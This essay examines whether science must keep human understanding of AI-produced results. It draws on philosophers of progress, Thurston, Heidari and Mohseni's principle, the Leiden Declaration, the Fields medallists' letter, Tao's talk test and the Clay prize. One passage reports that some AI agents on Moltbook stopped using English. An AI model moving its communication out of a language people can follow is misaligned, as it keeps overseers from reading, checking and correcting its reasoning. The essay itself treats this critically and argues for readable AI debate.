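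| Illusions of understanding | The difference between how well researchers say they understand a result and how well they answer questions about it | Psychologists have done it for everyday devices, but apparently nobody has for results from AI |

A field could estimate its backlog without examining every result. Suppose it picks 50 verified results at random and asks specialists to explain each one and answer questions about it. If they succeed with 15, the share that the field can explain is probably between about 19% and 44%. This range is wide, but repeating the exercise every year would reveal a large drop. The field should also separately sample the results that other work relies on most, since a random sample may contain few of them.

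Testing people without AI takes care. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to move to another platform, where they could watch screen recordings. Students who were simply asked whether they could manage without AI would probably overstate their ability.

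## How much understanding to insist on, and rules for keeping it

Suppose a field's specialists test themselves and find that they can explain only 30% of its verified results. Whether that is worrying depends partly on what science is for, which philosophers disagree about.

### What counts as progress

In *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007), Alexander Bird argued that science makes progress when scientists gain knowledge, not just true beliefs. He imagined a community that uses an irrational method, such as astrology, and by luck arrives at many true beliefs. The community gives them up when someone shows that the method is worthless. If only truth mattered, its science would have advanced until that day and then gone backwards. Bird thought that the progress came when the bad method was exposed. On his account, mathematics made progress as soon as the Lean community certified the Riemann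 proof, even though nobody understood it.

Finn Dellsén replied in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) that science makes progress when scientists understand more. One of his examples is Einstein's 1905 paper on why tiny particles in a liquid jiggle. Einstein explained the movement by collisions with molecules, but said the existing data were too imprecise for him to tell whether it was the Brownian motion that others had observed. He didn't yet know that he had explained Brownian motion, but few people would deny that physics had made a lot of progress. Scientists could also know more without making progress, by collecting accidental correlations.

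Heidari and Mohseni follow Dellsén in calling a correct result that nobody understands *potential* progress. But on Dellsén's broad definition, scientists understand more when they grasp how to correctly explain *or predict* more of the world. A biologist with AlphaFold can predict far more protein structures than she could in 2015. If knowing how to run the program counts as grasping how to predict, AlphaFold's output is already progress, and Dellsén's account gives no reason to insist on an explanation. If it doesn't count, someone has to say how much of the method a person must follow, and Humphreys's definition of opacity left much the same question open.

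Larry Laudan proposed in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that science progresses by solving problems, whether or not its theories are true. On this view, whether a result counts as progress depends on what people wanted to know. AlphaFold has largely solved the problem of what shape a natural protein takes, but not how the chain folds into it. The Riemann proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but many mathematicians also wanted to know why, and for them the problem is still open.

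A funder who agrees with Bird can reward a theorem when checkers certify it, while one who agrees with Dellsén might hold back part of the reward until somebody explains it.

### Thurston and the theory of foliations

Mathematicians had a version of this debate long before AI could prove anything difficult. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems, as Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Thurston thought people were uneasy about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn that from the proof. He thought their unease had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

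Thurston also described how mathematicians began to leave a field after he answered its questions too quickly. In the 1970s he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and proved many of the main theorems within a few years. Other mathematicians advised students to stay away because they thought he was using up the good questions. He believed that good questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and gave readers answers when many of them wanted a way of thinking about the subject. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more of his time on lectures, notes and background theory that others could use, and the field grew.

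This is one man's recollection, and people leave fields for many reasons. Still, it is probably the closest precedent for a sudden supply of correct answers from AI. It also shows that one person's understanding of the results may not be enough, because Thurston understood his theorems well.

### A principle and a two-part test

Heidari and Mohseni's principle allows for this. They hold that science must aim, among other things, at "durable, collective human understanding", and that this understanding should serve what people need and value. Understanding is *collective* if people divide it among themselves, so that no one grasps everything but the group can explain, check and contest its claims. It is *durable* if each generation passes these abilities on to the next. People's goals and values determine which parts of the world are worth understanding.

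They argue for the principle on the assumption that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on faults that developers might fix next year. They give three grounds:

- Understanding is an achievement that is valuable in itself, beyond the knowledge it brings.
- It lets people anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems they use.
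- A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand.

They derive from this a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions should set the goals of research, and researchers should judge hypotheses and methods.

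Under this test, how much a researcher can delegate depends on the task. She can delegate the most when checking work that people already understand, such as when Lean verifies a proof that a mathematician wrote. An AI system may suggest thousands of drug candidates, but a named researcher has to choose among them for reasons she can state. It may search and screen the papers for a systematic review, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. An ethnographer can't delegate her work in the same way, because her relationship with the people she studies is her method. Students should do the skilled parts of each task themselves until they are competent. Examiners, hiring committees and reviewers would check whether a researcher can answer for the work without AI.

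The first condition is difficult to apply to the Riemann hypothesis. When Alpöge and Claude started work, nobody could know whether people would understand any argument they found, so a strict reading of the condition would have forbidden the search. Heidari and Mohseni avoid this by letting a checked result enter the scientific record with the label "verified but not yet understood". The condition then restricts what people may claim after a search and what work they still have to do, but no longer which searches they may delegate. This is a weaker rule, though probably a more realistic one.

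### If delay costs lives

Suppose that AI-run research would take ten years to find a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, but the funder moves a tenth of the budget to explaining earlier results. If progress is proportional to funding, the treatment now takes about 11.1 years, and about 11,000 people die who would have lived. It is hard to justify those deaths on the grounds that understanding is valuable in itself.

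Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment as soon as trials show that it works, so no patient has to wait for an explanation. This answers the objection that the principle would keep working drugs off the market. Funders must still choose between explaining old results and finding new ones, but Heidari and Mohseni say their three grounds justify funding explanations even if that means fewer new results.

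In this example only the second ground seems strong enough. Explaining earlier results is worth 11,000 lives if it prevents or shortens disasters of about that size. Phenformin shows that such disasters happen, but nobody has measured how often an explanation would have averted one. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that, in extreme cases, human survival depends on keeping the ability to rebuild or replace the systems people rely on. This is a good reason to keep some experts in every important field, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to explain any particular drug.

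The objection is much weaker in pure mathematics, where a year's delay rarely causes deaths. AI has also produced unexplained results fastest there.

### If reliability is enough

Ortmann and others think that scientists can rely on an opaque system if tests have established that it is reliable. The argument can go further, because scientists already take most of what they know from colleagues. If a machine is right more often than a colleague, insisting on the colleague seems sentimental.

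Heidari and Mohseni answer that a human expert's understanding stays within the community, where others can question it and hold the expert to account. They add that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but understanding is an aim of its own. The second point won't persuade anyone who thinks science exists to supply reliable predictions, because it assumes an aim that such a person rejects.

Their better argument is that past accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy in new domains, and that confirming it requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the system. But CASP already provides such a check for AlphaFold, even though CASP's assessors don't know how proteins fold. People who understand the subject are needed when a system fails and nobody knows why, or when no good test exists. So a field that regularly gets new experimental answers can manage with less understanding than one that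 doesn't.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that this argument would weaken if people could independently confirm AI systems' reliability and aims. Their other two reasons would remain, but these depend more on a person's values.

### If AI systems are the ones who understand

An AI system might be able to explain a proof, answer "what if" questions about it and criticise other systems' proofs. If a person who could do all this would count as understanding the proof, it seems arbitrary to deny that a community containing such systems understands it. Some mathematicians reject the idea. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications' *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes Peter Scholze as saying that mathematics "can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians".

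Heidari and Mohseni reply that a machine's understanding would still not be human understanding. That alone would settle the argument only by definition, but they give two reasons why the difference matters. People can't direct or contest research that only machines understand. Current AI systems also can't answer for their claims as scientists do, because they have no reputation to lose and no profession can sanction them, although people can hold their developers to account. Heidari and Mohseni admit that if future systems could answer for their claims, it would be hard to deny them membership.

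This is a good reply if the machine's understanding never reaches people, but a weaker one if the machine can teach. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries with words, diagrams and simpler examples, set exercises and track what its students had understood. With a good one, a chemist could learn why a result holds when she needed to, much as she now asks a specialist. Insisting that someone master every result in advance would then seem excessive. The field would still need several such systems, in case an owner withdrew one, and enough trained people to notice bad teaching.

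Nobody knows whether a Teacher AI could always get people to understand its results. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than human-designed ones. The physicists can calculate how each design performs, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't see the main idea behind the designs. Krenn and Champion write that they have seen no practical effort to build a Teacher AI.

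A related objection concerns the second condition of the test. Funders choose most research questions with little public input, and an AI system that added up everyone's preferences might choose better. Heidari and Mohseni compare this with a perfect election forecast, which would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison is convincing for large decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer research. But hardly anyone votes on research priorities now, so the objection applies almost as much to today's funders as to the AI system.

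### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians have responded to AI with several public statements. The most detailed is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which sixteen people wrote after a conference in Leiden and published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

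The declaration asks authors to disclose their tools, take full responsibility for correctness, credit earlier work and never list an AI system as an author. It also asks mathematical societies to set standards for results from automated tools. These might include a human description of the central argument and, where appropriate, formal verification. Results should still go through peer review, and public laboratories should study automated mathematics independently of industry. The declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values is worth delaying results.

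Formal verification now takes much less work than the other requirement, a human description of the argument. Hales, cited in The Indian Express, says that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Writing the description still takes human time, and someone has to compare it with the formal proof. OpenAI has claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to a preprint mentioned in The Indian Express, the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. If that is right, a reader could understand the paper thoroughly and still not know why the formal proof works.

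Journals can reject papers that break these rules and funders can refuse grants, but neither can stop a company from posting manuscripts on its own site. The declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September, after thousands of AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published a letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that the letter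 had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

The letter contains no rules, but it does describe work that AI companies need mathematicians to do. The medallists wrote that ideas from AI "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. Mathematicians could refuse to do this work for a company that behaved badly, but they would then be left with the unexplained results themselves.

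Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that mathematics is in crisis, but denies that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means. He thinks the subject has benefited from having both. This is also a reason not to apply Heidari and Mohseni's principle too simply, since a field can insist on collective understanding without requiring each member to make it their main goal.

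Gowers also describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He listed the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and saw that they rise in equal steps. He didn't prove the theorem, but he later understood this part of algebra much better because he had discovered it himself. The story supports the medallists' claim that people learn from working on problems they don't solve. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that. So a student can still learn by trying a problem that an AI has already solved. But the AI's proof may well take away her reason to spend three years on it, because nobody gives a doctorate for proving what a machine has already proved. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao is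 concerned young mathematicians may lose years of work.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also replied, telling Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He wrote that standards of understanding change, and that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. But people wrote those pages, and each part had an author who understood it. Even such collective understanding can be lost, and some specialists have spent decades writing a shorter proof, partly because they fear that too few people will be able to follow the first one after they are gone.

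### Tao's alternative measure

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao said that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" had become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the area around them. Someone who reaches the answer too quickly may never try the other approaches that would have led to new ideas. CafeF's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học* (2026) reports that he repeated the argument at Harvard, where he advised mathematicians to leave technical searches to AI and concentrate on asking new questions and explaining theorems.

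Thurston's experience with foliations fits Tao's warning, but neither of them has measured the harm. Mathematicians who no longer have to solve a problem may use the time to explore more widely. To measure the effect, we would need to compare fields where AI has answered many questions with similar fields where it hasn't.

Tao made his most practical suggestion earlier in the year, at a symposium described in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). He said the right measure of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". Such a talk is harder to fake than a written explanation because the audience chooses the questions. A university could apply this test when it hires people or examines doctoral students, and Bumiller reports that Tao and others want stronger oral examinations.

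Finding speakers for the talks would be harder than finding time, since each speaker might need months of preparation. One weekly seminar with 40 talks a year would need over 17 years to cover the roughly 700 results that OpenAI released in October, but a hundred universities could share them at seven talks each. A good talk also shows only that the speaker understands the proof, so the field has gained less than it seems if nobody in the audience could give the same talk the following year.

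The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao proposes putting rough machine-made proofs in separate libraries for people to refine, rather than forcing them into journals designed for people. That would keep journals readable, but it wouldn't slow the supply of machine-made proofs. Two days after the Caltech lecture, eight institutions in China launched an alliance that aims to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to work on AI for mathematics. A company that held back its results for the sake of mathematics would have to expect others to publish theirs.

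### A prize for a proof nobody can explain

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge its million-dollar prize, according to IBTimes Australia. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules date from a "pre-AI era". They normally require that a solution appear in a recognised publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. By December no journal had published a complete account of the Riemann proof that people can read.

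The rules don't say whether mathematicians must understand a proof to accept it. They could easily accept this one because of Lean's checkers. The institute's only previous award suggests a higher standard. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. His papers were so terse that three teams spent years writing out the details. Clay awarded him the prize in 2010, after specialists had been teaching the argument for some time.

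The institute could follow that precedent by waiting until several people who didn't write the Riemann proof can explain it. This would cost it nothing extra and would encourage Alpöge and others to finish a readable account. Changing what acceptance means after someone has met the old standard might seem unfair, so the institute would do better to announce the requirement for its remaining problems too. A million dollars matters much less to a large AI company than to a mathematician, but the recognition may matter to both.

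### Reviewers and rival machines

Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do mechanical checks of statistics, code and references, but would require a human reviewer for every paper to understand its central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. The editor would know the reviewer's name, but the public would not have to. Heidari and Mohseni support keeping human judgment in peer review by citing Michael Hochberg and Thrall's warning in *AI will reorganize science* (2026) that science may be reorganised around AI evaluators.

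Journals could enforce this rule now. A reviewer who has to explain a recommendation can't easily pass on a machine's opinion. If she can't follow a step, Heidari and Mohseni want her to tell the authors. The rule would keep a proof like the original 17-million-line one out of journals until someone had written a version that a person can understand. It would also take more of reviewers' time, which is already scarce, so Heidari and Mohseni would limit how many papers each author may submit. That limit would be unfair to a careful author who has a productive year, and it wouldn't affect anyone who publishes elsewhere.

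In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that AI systems should disagree with one another, because breakthroughs usually come from groups whose members think differently. One of their examples is research on peptic ulcers. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid, and a study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the idea, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found strong evidence that bacteria caused ulcers. If every laboratory had consulted the same AI system in 1960, it might have advised them all to study acid.

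Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each solver improves an answer until she gets stuck, then passes it on. The best individual solvers often think alike and get stuck at the same point, so under certain conditions a varied group does better than a group of the best. One condition is that every answer short of the best can be improved by at least one available solver. AI systems that learned from much the same text may not meet this condition, because they could all miss the same improvement. Laboratories would need systems that differ in their data and methods, not copies of one model with different instructions.

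Singer and Garzino Demo think that varied teams could also address the worry that AI systems can't explain themselves. Arguments between systems might leave a useful record of objections and answers, but only if people can read it. Carter mentions that some agents stopped using English on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. He regards Moltbook as closer to junk than to science. Still, a laboratory that lets its systems criticise one another should require them to use a language that people can follow.

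### Carter's translation layer

Carter proposes a "translation layer" between human and machine science instead of a slowdown in AI research. It would include archives for AI findings and systems that explain discoveries rather than make them. Protein databases and preprint servers are partial precedents, although nobody designed them for so much material. He also wants researchers to study how communities of AI scientists develop, to see where their concepts begin to differ from human ones.

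A translation layer is the only proposal here that would increase the supply of explanations rather than ration or reward them. It works only if machines can explain their findings and people can tell good explanations from bad ones. The gravitational-wave detectors give some reason to doubt that machines can do this, and the tests of understanding used on people would help with judging the explanations. No one can make scientists use a translation layer, but funders could pay for one and publish how often scientists who used it passed such tests.

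The table compares the proposals. Its entry for the Clay prize assumes that the institute decides to require human understanding.

| Proposal | What it requires | Who could enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leiden Declaration* | Disclosure of tools, human responsibility and peer review | Journals, societies and funders, but not over what companies post themselves | Authors' and referees' time, and some delay |
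| Fields medallists' letter | No specific rules, only that understanding stay the main goal | Nobody, though mathematicians can withhold their help | Unexplained results if they do withhold it |
| Tao's measure | Someone who can give a talk on the proof and answer questions | Universities, when they hire and examine | Months of preparation for a hard proof |
| Clay prize | An account that people other than its authors can explain | The Clay Institute | A longer wait for the winner |
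| Named human reviewers | A person who grasps the argument and answers for the verdict | Journals | Scarce reviewers, and limits on submissions |
| Differing AI systems | Independently built systems that criticise one another readably | Laboratories and funders | More computing, and people to follow the arguments |
| Carter's translation layer | Archives and tools that explain machine findings | Nobody, though funders could pay for it | Years of development that may not succeed |

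A field can apply different standards to different results. It could accept a minor lemma with only an honest label. Once many papers depend on a result, the field could ask for at least two people at different institutions who can give Tao's talk, so that the understanding survives if one of them retires. When a mistake could injure people, the field should also have someone who can recognise and investigate a failure, whether or not anyone can explain the result completely.
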